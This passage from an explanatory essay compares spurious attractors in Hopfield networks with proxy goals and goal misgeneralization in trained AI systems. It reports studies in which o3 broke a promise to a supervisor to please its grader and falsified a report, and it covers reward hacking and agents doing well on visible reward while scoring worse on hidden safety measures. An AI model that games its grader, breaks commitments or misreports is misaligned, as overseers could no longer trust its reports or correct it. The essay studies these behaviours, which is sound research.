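| 10 | 0.8 | 9 | far from stable |
| 20 | 1.6 | 3 | unstable on average |
| 50 | 3.9 | 0.6 | barely stable |
| 100 | 7.8 | 0.2 | stable |

All four networks store far more examples than the capacity of 0.138 per neuron allows, and almost none of the stored examples is an attractor. The last network is the worst of the four when judged by the list of examples but the best when judged by the concepts.

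With unlimited examples, the interference falls to what it would be if the network had stored the 20 concepts directly. The limit is then 0.138 concepts per neuron, which McAlister's group also derived. A network's capacity for concepts is therefore limited, as it is for patterns. Above that limit, the group found only weak attractors away from the prototypes, and more examples did not help.

### Learning rules that treat the concept as a mistake

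Several methods that improve recall of a list also weaken concepts. An error-correcting rule such as the perceptron treats a move from a stored example to the concept as an error, and correcting it weakens the concept. The projection rule goes further because it cancels every overlap between the stored examples, and those overlaps are the only evidence of what the examples have in common.

Benedetti, Dotsenko and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks*, changed the projection rule to correct for the expected overlaps between stored examples instead of their actual overlaps. The expected overlap is a fixed value for two examples of the same concept and zero for examples of different concepts. Using this rule therefore requires knowing which examples belong together and how similar they should be, but the rule ignores the accidental details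 of each example.

The resulting network has several kinds of attractor near each concept. They are easiest to see with four examples that each match the concept at 87.5% of neurons, one of the cases in the paper. At a very low load, an equal vote of all four cannot be stable, because the examples split two against two at some neurons and nothing decides the result. The network can break these ties in two ways:

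- It can ignore one example and take the majority vote of the other three. Benedetti and colleagues call this the outlier-excluding solution.
- It can follow one example everywhere except where all three others disagree with it, which they call the class representative.

A short calculation shows that both states match the concept at 95.7% of neurons, so that measure alone cannot tell them apart. Benedetti and colleagues make the same point about their simulations of 8,192 neurons, where the difference appeared only in the overlaps with individual examples. At somewhat higher loads, interference from other concepts breaks the ties at random, and a vote that favours no example becomes stable.

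In their theory, all these attractors are metastable. The states of lowest energy are the same as in the Hopfield model, so a network that ran for long enough at a temperature above zero would leave the concepts, although the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the network. The theory fits the simulations almost perfectly at low loads and less well near the loads where each kind of attractor disappears. Every simulation started exactly on a concept, so the simulations show that the attractors exist but don't measure how often a network would reach them from a poor cue.

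According to work that Benedetti and colleagues review, unlearning that stops at the right moment removes mixtures of examples from different concepts and keeps mixtures of examples from the same concept. The table of inputs suggests why. The weakest input is 0.50 for a vote of unrelated patterns and 0.68 for a vote of three examples of one concept, so a procedure that weakens all mixtures will destroy the mixtures of unrelated patterns first. If it runs too long, it will destroy the concepts too.

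### Mixtures of features

Even a mixture of unrelated patterns is sometimes what a designer wants. In a random-features model, each example is made by taking a weighted sum of hidden features and keeping only the signs. Serricchio and colleagues tested Daydreaming on correlated patterns of this kind. *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (2023) reports that a network with the plain Hebb rule also turns the features into attractors, provided there are enough examples and they are correlated enough.

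We can see how this comes about by averaging the Hebb rule over many examples. Let D be the number of features and let fᵢᵏ be the value of feature k at neuron i. If the weights come from a normal distribution, the average product of an example's values at neurons i and j is

(2/π) × arcsin((1/D) × Σₖ fᵢᵏfⱼᵏ)

When there are many features, the arcsine is almost equal to its argument, which leaves the Hebb rule applied to the features and multiplied by a constant. The constant makes no difference at zero temperature. So a network that has stored enough examples has nearly the same connections as one that stored the features themselves, and it also has the mixtures of those features.

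Those mixtures are combinations of features, as the examples themselves were. *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024) found that such a network develops attractors at examples it never received, built from the same features, and explained them as spurious states of the learned features. With 1,000 neurons and 20 features, the features' load is 0.02, below the load of about 0.03 at which three-pattern mixtures fail, and there are 9,120 equal mixtures of three. If the examples are mixtures of this kind, thousands of valid examples can be attractors, including ones the network has never seen.

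*Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (2025) contrasts generalisation with most earlier work, which tried to retrieve only stored patterns and treated spurious states as failures. To generalise, a network must develop new attractors at patterns it has not stored.

A similar contrast arises in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Training teaches the model to guess the clean image behind a noisy one. With a finite set of training images, the best possible guess is an average of those images, each weighted by

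e^(−d²/(2σ²))

where d is its distance from the noisy image and σ is the noise level. If the images all have the same length as lists of numbers, this is exactly how the exponential networks of Ramsauer and colleagues update their state, with a steepness β of 1/σ². At high noise the average blends many images. As the noise falls, the energy valleys separate, and practically every run ends on a single training image.

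A diffusion model that made the best possible guess at every step would only reproduce its training images. A real model produces new images because its guesses differ from the best possible ones. If only the training images count as intended, every new image is spurious, but people use these models to get new images.

### Familiar and unfamiliar states

If some unintended attractors are errors and others are not, a network or an outside observer needs a test to tell them apart. With such a test, pseudorehearsal could discard the mixtures among its stand-ins for stored memories and rehearse only real memories.

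Hopfield proposed in 1982 that a network can recognise whether a cue is familiar. In his model, neurons take the values 0 and 1, so a neuron at 0 sends nothing to the others. If every neuron needs an input above some positive threshold to be active, the network has a likely end state in which all neurons are silent. A cue that does not resemble any memory closely enough ends there, so an observer can infer from the silence that the cue was unfamiliar.

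The effect on mixtures depends on the threshold. Inputs in the 0-and-1 version are half as large as in the table above. With few patterns and a threshold of 0.3, a stored pattern is stable because its active neurons receive 0.5. In a majority vote of three unrelated patterns, most of the active neurons receive only 0.25 and switch off. The vote of three examples is stable because its weakest active neurons receive 0.34, but the examples are not, because some of their active neurons receive only 0.14. This threshold therefore removes the unwanted mixture and keeps the concept, but the network no longer recalls a pattern from a cue with more than 20% of its values wrong.

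A second sign of familiarity is energy. In a network of N neurons, storing a random pattern lowers the energy of that state by N/2. The energies of states the network has not seen vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(P/2) for P stored patterns. With 1,000 neurons and 20,000 patterns, the drop is 500 and the standard deviation is 100. A cutoff halfway between the average energies of seen and unseen states would misjudge only about 0.6% of cases, so the network can recognise its stored patterns even though it holds about 145 times as many as it could recall.

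But this test applies to random states, not attractors. The network reaches an attractor by lowering its energy, so every attractor looks familiar, including the spurious ones. In a well-filled memory, the deepest spin-glass states would look even more familiar than the stored patterns.

### The energy profile

Robins and McCallum (2004), in *A robust method for distinguishing between learned and spurious attractors*, examined how a state's energy is spread over the neurons instead of its total energy. Each neuron contributes according to how strongly its input supports its present value, and sorting the neurons by this support gives what they call an energy profile. They summarised the profile in a stability ratio, which compares the tenth of the neurons with the least support to the tenth with the most. In networks of 32 neurons, the ratio differed clearly enough between learned and spurious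 states for a single cutoff to separate them.

In a large network with few patterns, every neuron in a stored pattern receives the same support, so the ratio of the weakest support to the strongest is 1. In a majority vote of three patterns, a quarter of the neurons receive 3/2 and the others 1/2, so the ratio is 1/3. An observer can measure this ratio without a list of the patterns.

Interference spoils the contrast as the memory fills, because it makes the support uneven in stored patterns too. We can estimate by how much from the noise calculation, in which the support for a pattern's neurons has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √α, where α is the load:

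| Load | Stability ratio of a stored pattern | Stability ratio of a three-pattern mixture |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | not stable |
| 0.10 | 0.29 | not stable |

A cutoff of 0.4 perfectly separates stored patterns from unintended attractors at a load of 0.02, but rejects the stored patterns at 0.10. The cutoff that Robins and McCallum needed also shifted between trials and networks, and differences in interference are a likely cause. An observer who has no list of the stored patterns and does not know the load would not know where to set the cutoff.

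In *Hopfield networks as a model of prototype-based category learning*, Gorman, Robins and Knott (2017) found that prototypes differ in the ratio from both trained patterns and other spurious states. Their networks learned a category's prototype as a strong, stable attractor without being trained on it. But with a second prototype added, no test run settled within 1,000 iterations. McAlister and colleagues later attributed this mainly to the error-correcting learning rule, and formed many prototypes at once with the Hebb rule.

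### How well the tests work

McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025) report the most detailed measurements in *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*. They gave simple classifiers the whole sorted profile of 256 neurons instead of the stability ratio alone. The classifiers were trained on states from ten networks and tested on states from 100 others. Even a single-layer classifier did well, and much deeper ones scored only about 0.01 higher on a scale where 1 is perfect.

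In a typical result, for networks that stored 100 examples of each of 20 prototypes, the classifier correctly identified 95.6% of the prototypes, 99.2% of the spurious states and 74.1% of the stored examples. These figures overstate its reliability, because fewer than 5% of the states it labelled as prototypes were prototypes.

Most of the states wrongly labelled as prototypes were stored examples. An observer could exclude nearly all of those by checking whether the state is stable, since the examples in these overloaded networks are not attractors. Spurious states are harder to exclude. The classifier mistook only 0.8% of them for prototypes, but they outnumbered the prototypes by almost 150 to one, so about 44% of the attractors it labelled as prototypes were prototypes. A test like this has to be extremely accurate to be useful when spurious states are so much more common than the states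 it looks for.

The tests failed under four conditions:

- **More prototypes.** With 10 prototypes in 256 neurons (a load of 0.04), nearly all the classifiers did extremely well. With 20 (0.08), the profiles of prototypes and spurious states moved closer together. Classifiers that had learned from networks with 10 prototypes did much worse on networks with 20.
- **Weak prototypes.** If the examples disagreed with the prototype at 30% of neurons, or if there were only 10 or 20 of them, the prototype was usually not stable. Classifiers that learned from such networks could not judge strong prototypes.
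- **Memories close to capacity.** In networks that stored unrelated patterns, classifiers were almost perfect at 10 patterns, but the profiles of stored and spurious states became very similar near the limit of about 35. The single-layer classifier still did well at 30.
- **Mixed kinds of network.** When the classifiers had to handle networks that stored unrelated patterns and networks that formed prototypes, their main error was to confuse stored patterns with prototypes, which have extremely similar profiles.

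The stability ratio usually gave the poorest results, but it carried over from very noisy examples to cleaner ones better than the other methods did.

A designer can also add a checksum to each pattern in advance, a few extra values calculated from the others, as in a 1994 method by Gascuel and colleagues that McAlister and colleagues describe. A spurious state should have the right checksum only by chance, so ten extra neurons would let through about one in a thousand. This rate does not depend on the load as long as patterns remain retrievable. However, the test would also reject most prototypes, because a prototype's checksum is a vote of its examples' checksums and need not match the one calculated from the rest of the pattern.

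### What no test of the network can tell

Classifiers confuse stored patterns with prototypes because the two can be the same attractors, not because the classifiers are weak. When many examples of a concept enter the Hebb rule, their random errors average out, and the connection between two neurons approaches the one that the concept would have produced, multiplied by (1 − 2p)². *A spectral approach to Hebbian-like neural networks* (Agliari, Fachechi and Luongo, 2024) analyses this limit through the eigenvalues of the connections. With unlimited examples and the dreaming formula carried to its end, the relevant eigenvectors span the same space as the hidden patterns. A network that stored the concepts directly and one that received only examples of them then have the same attractors with the same relative energy profiles, although those attractors are on the designer's list only for the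 first network.

An observer who has the list of examples can also check whether the patterns that an attractor resembles are similar to one another. If they are, the attractor is probably the concept they share, and if they are unrelated, it is probably an accidental mixture. This rule would accept the vote of three noisy examples and reject "Walter, grey".

It would also reject a valid new combination of features, because features are unrelated to one another too. Suppose one designer stores 20 unrelated patterns and wants the network to recall only those, while another trains a network on thousands of examples built from the same 20 patterns as features and wants new examples of the same kind. The two networks end up with nearly the same connections, and both have an attractor at the majority vote of three of the 20 patterns, which is an error in the first network but a correct answer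 in the second.

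## What is a proxy goal, and can an attractor be a goal?

The same attractor can be an error for one designer and a correct answer for another. More generally, a machine learning system may score well throughout training and still work towards an objective its designers did not intend. Such an objective is a proxy goal if it was correlated with the intended one during training. Before comparing proxy goals with spurious attractors, we need to know where proxy goals come from and whether a state that a network settles into can be a goal.

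### Two objectives

Engineers usually choose a score for a machine-learning system instead of writing its behavior by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the system's parameters (in a neural network, mostly the strengths of its connections) to raise that score. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call the score the base objective and ask what, if anything, the trained system itself pursues.

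Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers aren't optimizers either. Training could, however, produce a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best by some criterion of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and its criterion the mesa-objective.

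They also define a behavioral objective as the objective an observer would infer from a system's behavior. Every system has one, though it may be as trivial as a bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap, which it achieves perfectly.

In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The base objective rewards reaching a door, but an agent that seeks red things will earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, that agent will walk past the doors.

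The base objective can also be wrong to begin with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misspecification and uses goal misgeneralisation for cases where the system draws the wrong lesson from its training data. In its example of misspecification, an experiment found that human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but not at giving correct answers.

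### How a proxy survives training

Training scores only results, so two objectives that lead to the same behavior in every training situation earn the same score, which gives no basis for preferring either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies there.

*The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), by Hubinger and the same co-authors, gives a case where the ambiguity remains even though the data could resolve it. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp rather than the button, but a system that wants button presses and one that wants light will both press the button as often as they can.

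The essay sorts proxies by how they come to match the base objective. Three of its cases involve a cleaning robot:

| Type | What the robot pursues | Why it cleans during training | What it may do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect | Sweeping dusty floors as often as possible | Sweeping cleans the floor | Scatter the dust and sweep again |
| Instrumental | Dust in its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest source of dust | Vacuum the soil from a potted plant |
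| Suboptimality | As little matter in existence as possible | It wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt | Stop cleaning when it learns otherwise |

In a fourth type, approximate alignment, the system cannot represent the base objective exactly and pursues the closest version it can.

Proxies may also be easier to learn. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain doesn't need this calculation. The essay argues that complex environments increase this advantage, because they offer more proxies and make the full calculation harder.

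More training doesn't necessarily help. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why a trained model falls short of its objective: the model may be too limited, the data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best solution. Only the finite data change the objective itself, because training optimizes performance on the sample. A larger model or a longer run would still leave many solutions that fit the sample equally well.

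### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of reward. The levels varied widely, except that the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

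When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin, which had appeared to be their goal, and ran to the end of the level.

Raw success rates can hide this. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the training on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since a player running right collects many coins by accident. The paper suggests that its agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

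A little variety in training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that goal generalization improved greatly when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. The proxy was harder to remove in a maze game. Langosco's agents learned to go to the top right corner when the cheese was always there, and they still did so when the cheese could be anywhere in a moderately large region around that corner during training.

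Langosco and colleagues also tried to identify the proxy. When an agent runs to the end of a level, its goal might be to move right or to reach the wall. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the training method uses a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and in 950 test images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The two components had learned different proxies, so it's hard to say that the system as a whole had one goal.

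Langosco and colleagues formally test for a goal by comparing how probable a system's behavior is if it is an agent pursuing some reward with how probable it is if it is a device following fixed rules. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent, against 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck. The test is based on behavior, and they say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, so the best-known example of a proxy goal is not known to involve a represented goal.

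### Reward-seeking in language models

In language models, the proxy that has recently received the most attention is the grading process. A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what the model believed.

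Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Neither set describes how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they needed it to finish a coding task.

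The researchers did this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Only the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior, even though the company's leadership in those documents wanted the task done. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

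The models showed the same trend on matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, they increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. Learning to reward hack, which means cheating on tests to get a high score, had a similar effect. The grader's supposed preference for one way of writing lists shifted gpt-oss-120b's choice by 33 percentage points before it learned to reward hack and by 86 points afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

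The evidence for a trend comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on documents may also change a model in ways other than its beliefs. To explain the results, though, those changes would have to affect late versions more than early ones, and conflicts with the grader more than other conflicts. The researchers also tried the method on three models, each trained to please a different target: a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method generally identified the right target, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

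Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found a related gap in text versions of some classic safety tests, which give the agent a visible reward and score its safety separately, out of its view. Before any further training, models earned high visible reward but did worse on the hidden score. Training them on the visible reward widened the gap. Some behavior that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task, so good behavior in these tests is weak evidence of a good goal.

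Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this a goal. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and count it only if the model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about it. This is stricter than Langosco's test, which needs no evidence about what the system represents. Højmark's definition still leaves open whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) avoids the question by measuring three abilities: judging one's own answer, predicting what the imperfect test will accept, and finding a way to exploit the difference.

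### Flint's optimizing systems

Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking "a natural attractor" of reinforcement learning. They mean that training tends to lead there, not that a model's internal activity settles into a particular state. The case for calling such a state a goal comes from Flint (2020). *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any point in a broad basin of attraction towards a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so even if disturbed on the way.

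One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess with another number while the program is running, it still arrives at the right answer. Most software would fail or give a wrong result after such interference. A team building a house can also recover from interference, since it will replace a wall that someone removes overnight.

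Flint points out that his optimizing systems are dynamical systems with attractors, so a Hopfield network counts as one almost by definition. It also counts as one at its spurious attractors. Suppose a large network stores three random patterns and is in the mixture state given by their majority vote. If we flip a random 30% of its neurons, its overlap with each pattern falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Every neuron's input shrinks in the same proportion but keeps its sign, so the network returns to the mixture. It would recover a stored pattern from the same disturbance. The mixture is easier to dislodge only when we choose the neurons to flip as harmfully as possible. Flipping just over a twelfth of them is then enough, half as many as for a stored pattern.

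The definition doesn't specify which states are the network's targets. If all its stable states are targets, every run succeeds, but if only the designer's patterns and their reverses are, every run that ends in a spurious attractor fails. Any single attractor, intended or not, also meets the definition within its own basin.

Flint also distinguishes optimizing systems by their retargetability, meaning whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory registers can send a robot with a vase to a different place, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different valley. A tree is in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the genes in all its cells. A Hopfield network resembles the tree because no separate part of it holds its target. To store a new pattern in 10,000 neurons, the Hebb rule changes each of the nearly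 50 million connections by a tiny amount.

### The marble in the bowl

Flint himself says that a ball rolling into a valley meets his definition. *Defining optimization*, a page from a research wiki on the theory of agents, accepts that attractors are optimizers but describes agents as the more interesting kind. It adds that no formal definition is generally accepted.

Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, inspired the view that a system has a goal if it reaches some state from many starting points and returns to it after disturbances. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau (1992) objects that a marble in a bowl does both. He then examines attempts to exclude the marble by requiring more complexity, such as Ernest Nagel's requirement of independent variables. If this means that at least two independent forces must restore the state, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet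 below it qualifies, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back. A Hopfield network would also qualify, since thousands of separate connections push a flipped neuron back to its old value. But the magnet doesn't give the pendulum a goal, and it isn't obvious why adding neurons would give a network one.

Bedau's other objection matters more for spurious attractors. If a system's goal is whatever state it maintains, a fault gives the system a different goal instead of making it fail at its original one. A network stuck in "Walter, grey" would then be achieving its goal. Bedau concludes that the approach fails because it tries to define goals without reference to value.

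*Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, identifies goals with attractors, but only with temporary ones in the interaction between an organism's senses and movements. These attractors are goals because they are connected to the organism's effort to maintain itself. A Hopfield network makes no such effort, so its attractors would not be goals on this account.

### A goal that the system represents

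By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the marble has no goal because it doesn't search and represents no objective. Flint illustrates what search adds by comparing the marble with a robot that has the goal of getting it to the bottom of the valley. If we put a barrier in the valley, the marble stops behind it, but the robot can lift the marble over. A Hopfield network at zero temperature behaves like the marble, because it stops at the first local minimum it reaches.

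The distinction is less sharp than it looks. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) writes that a ball rolling around obstacles seems to be trying to get down, though the intention is only in the watcher's mind. A program called Builder, which rebuilds its tower of blocks whenever someone knocks it over, seems to have a real goal, but Minsky finds it not so different from the ball once we know how it works. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Their standard would exclude the CoinRun agents unless someone finds search inside them.

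The best argument that a Hopfield network represents a goal is that each neuron in effect compares its two possible values and takes the one with the lower energy, which is a simple kind of search. But no part of the network calculates the energy, and having an energy isn't enough to show a represented goal, since a magnet has one too.

Even if the energy counts as an objective, the attractors are places where the pursuit of that one goal ends, not goals themselves. Stored patterns and mixtures are better or worse results by the same measure, with lower energy being better. In a well-filled memory, the states with the lowest energy are spin-glass states, not the patterns the designer stored.

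## How far does a spurious attractor resemble a proxy goal?

A spurious attractor could be a good small model of how unintended goals arise, even if it is not itself a goal. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, so the case for it has to draw on both the physics of associative memory and research on goal misgeneralization.

The nearest published work compares unintended attractors with false memories. *Confabulation dynamics in a reservoir computer* (O'Hagan, Keane and Flynn, 2025) studies networks whose internal connections are random and fixed. Training adjusts only an output layer, so that the network reproduces a signal such as the path of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion. The network then runs on its own, with its output fed back as input. It reproduces the signal from some starting states, but from others it can end in a motion it was not trained to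 produce, which O'Hagan and colleagues call an untrained attractor. They liken this to confabulation, in which a person fills a gap in memory with something plausible but false. Their output layer includes squared terms to prevent mirror images of the trained motion, which are similar to the reversed patterns of a Hopfield network.

### The case for the comparison

Spurious attractors and proxy goals are both unintended products of the procedure that produces the intended result. When the Hebb rule stores three memories, it also makes the mixture "Walter, grey" stable. Similarly, agents trained with a reward for collecting coins learned to run to the end of the level.

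Spurious attractors and proxy goals can also both go unnoticed while the system starts near familiar cases. At a load of 0.10, an associative memory restores moderately damaged copies of its patterns almost perfectly, although its deepest minima are spin-glass states. The CoinRun agents reached the coin as long as it was in its usual place.

Spurious attractors and proxy goals are both stable, but in different ways. *Oscillations in Spurious States of the Associative Memory Model with Synaptic Depression* (2014) notes that a network behaves much the same in a memory state as in a spurious one, because both are equilibria. Unintended preferences can also last. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents for 3 million steps to reach an object of one shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained copies of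 these agents for another 3 million steps to reach a second object. When the retrained copies later met pairs of objects, they still favoured features of the first goal, including features that the second goal lacked. A spurious attractor survives disturbances to the neurons' values while the connections stay fixed, whereas these preferences survived changes to the connections.

The designer's list of targets does not determine what either system has learned. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), a network can form attractors near examples it never stored, while the stored examples remain retrievable. In CoinRun, the training rewards fit the goal of reaching the wall as well as the goal of reaching the coin.

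These similarities hold for many procedures with side effects. The comparison is more useful if the two problems also share a mechanism, because a remedy for one might then work on the other.

### Interference and correlation

A proxy goal depends on a correlation in the training data, which is why a few levels with randomly placed coins could greatly improve the CoinRun agents. Mixture attractors form even when the stored patterns are uncorrelated, so a designer can't prevent them by removing correlations.

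But goals can also interfere with one another. In Brown and Young's mazes, training on one feature sometimes raised or lowered the value of another, an effect they call feature confusion. If the second feature was absent from training, its correlation with reward can't explain the change. Agents whose goals had included more distinct features also pursued a wider range of objects. An agent trained on red crosses and then on black diamonds might therefore pursue a red diamond, which was never a goal. That would closely resemble "Walter, grey", although here each feature accompanied reward at some point.

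The Hebb rule adds up the patterns, so the order in which the designer stores them makes no difference, but order mattered in the mazes when the two goals shared a feature. The shared feature became stronger, and the agents valued the new feature of the second goal much less than they otherwise would have. This is probably because an agent that already pursues diamonds gets most of the reward for reaching black diamonds, and has little to gain from learning to value black. The Hebb rule doesn't measure success, so it can't produce this kind of interference.

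Mixtures resemble proxies in that adding neurons doesn't remove them. If a memory of 1,000 patterns grows from 10,000 neurons to 100,000, its load falls from 0.10 to 0.01. Mixtures of three patterns are unstable at the higher load and stable at the lower one, so the larger memory has mixtures that the smaller one lacks. Similarly, a larger agent trained on the same CoinRun levels would have no more evidence about the coin than a smaller one. Spin-glass states are less like proxies in this respect, because the patterns become the memory's deepest minima again when the load falls to 0.01.

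Changing the type of neuron can remove most spurious attractors, as Roudi and Treves found with graded outputs. Network design also affects proxy goals, since the image-processing networks in Brown and Young's agents generally gave shape more weight than colour. But a different design would only change which proxy the agent prefers, unless it happened to favour the intended goal, because the proxy and the intended goal both fit ambiguous training levels.

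### Credit for a proxy

The Hebb rule sets the connections from the patterns to be stored, and no later step strengthens a mixture because the network reached it. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, strengthens whatever leads to reward, so a proxy goal that produces the right actions is strengthened as much as the intended goal.

The effect can be drastic. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on 1,500 transcripts by two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they are labelled A and refuses if they are labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The model then answered as each character about half the time. The researchers next rewarded it for correct answers to 480 questions, all labelled A, and it came to answer as Alice almost every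 time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse a simplified case in which training changes only how often the model follows each of several fixed policies. Let wᵢ be the share of policy i, which is proportional to e^(ηᵢ). Training then changes ηᵢ at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − R)

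where rᵢ is the policy's average reward and R is the average over all the policies. Policies that earn less than the best one die out. Among policies that earn the same, the most common one gains fastest, because its share multiplies the rate.

Suppose the intended policy starts with a share of 20%, a proxy that earns the same reward has 40%, and a policy that earns nothing has the other 40%. Solving the equations shows that when the useless policy has fallen to 1%, the proxy has 88% and the intended policy only 11%. If training continued forever, the proxy's share would approach 100%, even though both policies earn the same reward. In unlearning, by contrast, the attractor that the network reaches most often loses the most.

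Feedback during training does not prevent spurious attractors. O'Hagan and colleagues trained their output layer to minimize the difference between its output and the signal, and still got untrained attractors. They argue that because the neurons' values are bounded, a network that fails to reproduce the signal has to end up in some other attractor. They expect the same in other learning systems with bounded states. The perceptron rule can also leave spurious attractors, because it checks every stored pattern but none of the network's other states.

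Alice's refusals arose in much the same way as a spurious attractor. The second stage of training included no questions with the label B, so nothing rewarded or discouraged the refusals. They spread because they belonged to a policy that scored well on the other questions. A mixture likewise depends on connections that keep the stored patterns stable. In both cases the unwanted behavior is a by-product of something that fits the training data. But the researchers deliberately built in Alice's refusals, so the experiment doesn't show how such a policy would arise by itself.

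This parallel between by-products doesn't extend to the proxy itself. An agent that runs to the wall is rewarded for it throughout training, while a Hebbian network never enters its mixture states while storing patterns.

### Wrong minima or a wrong objective

In a lightly loaded memory, a mixture has higher energy than a stored pattern. The energy function ranks the two correctly, but the search stops too early, so a better search usually leads to a stored pattern. More capability has the opposite effect on a proxy goal, because an agent that aims for the wall will reach it more reliably as it gets better at moving through levels.

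A spurious attractor resembles a proxy goal more closely at loads between about 0.05 and 0.138, where the spin-glass states have the lowest energy. The designer wants the network to have a large overlap with one stored pattern, but small overlaps with many patterns can give a lower energy, so a better search for low-energy states would lead the network away from the intended pattern.

In this version of the analogy, the proxy goal corresponds to low energy rather than to any one attractor, and the spin-glass states are where lowering the energy leads. The analogy also reproduces the way a proxy can pass its tests, because a network that starts near a pattern stops there before it can reach a state of lower energy.

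Spurious attractors still differ from proxy goals in two ways. First, the designer chose the energy by choosing the Hebb rule, so the fault is closer to a misspecified reward than to a goal the system picked up from ambiguous data. Second, the spin-glass states have little in common beyond low energy. There are exponentially many of them, and an observer who watched the network settle into several would find no recognisable target.

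Unintended goals can be far more orderly than spurious attractors. Brown and Young recorded which object each agent reached first in 276 pairings of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that had never appeared in training. They gave each object one score per agent and assumed that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the rest, compared with 50% expected by chance. Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never met together.

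### Starting states and new environments

A memory reaches a spurious attractor because of the state it starts in, whereas a proxy goal becomes visible when the environment changes. This difference largely disappears if we treat the agent and its environment as one system.

In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) studied agents on small grids, mostly 8 by 8, that learned to reach whichever square the researcher named as the target. They received a reward only on arrival. After training, each agent always made the move its network valued most, so for a given target every square led to exactly one next square. Dash could therefore list all the attractors and their basins exactly by following these moves from every square. Some attractors were what the paper calls spurious fixed points, where the agent stays on a square that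 is not the target, for example because it keeps trying to walk through a wall.

Dash mapped 7,760 combinations of a trained agent and a target, from five experimental settings with 20 training runs each:

| What the map looks like | Share of maps | Average success rate |
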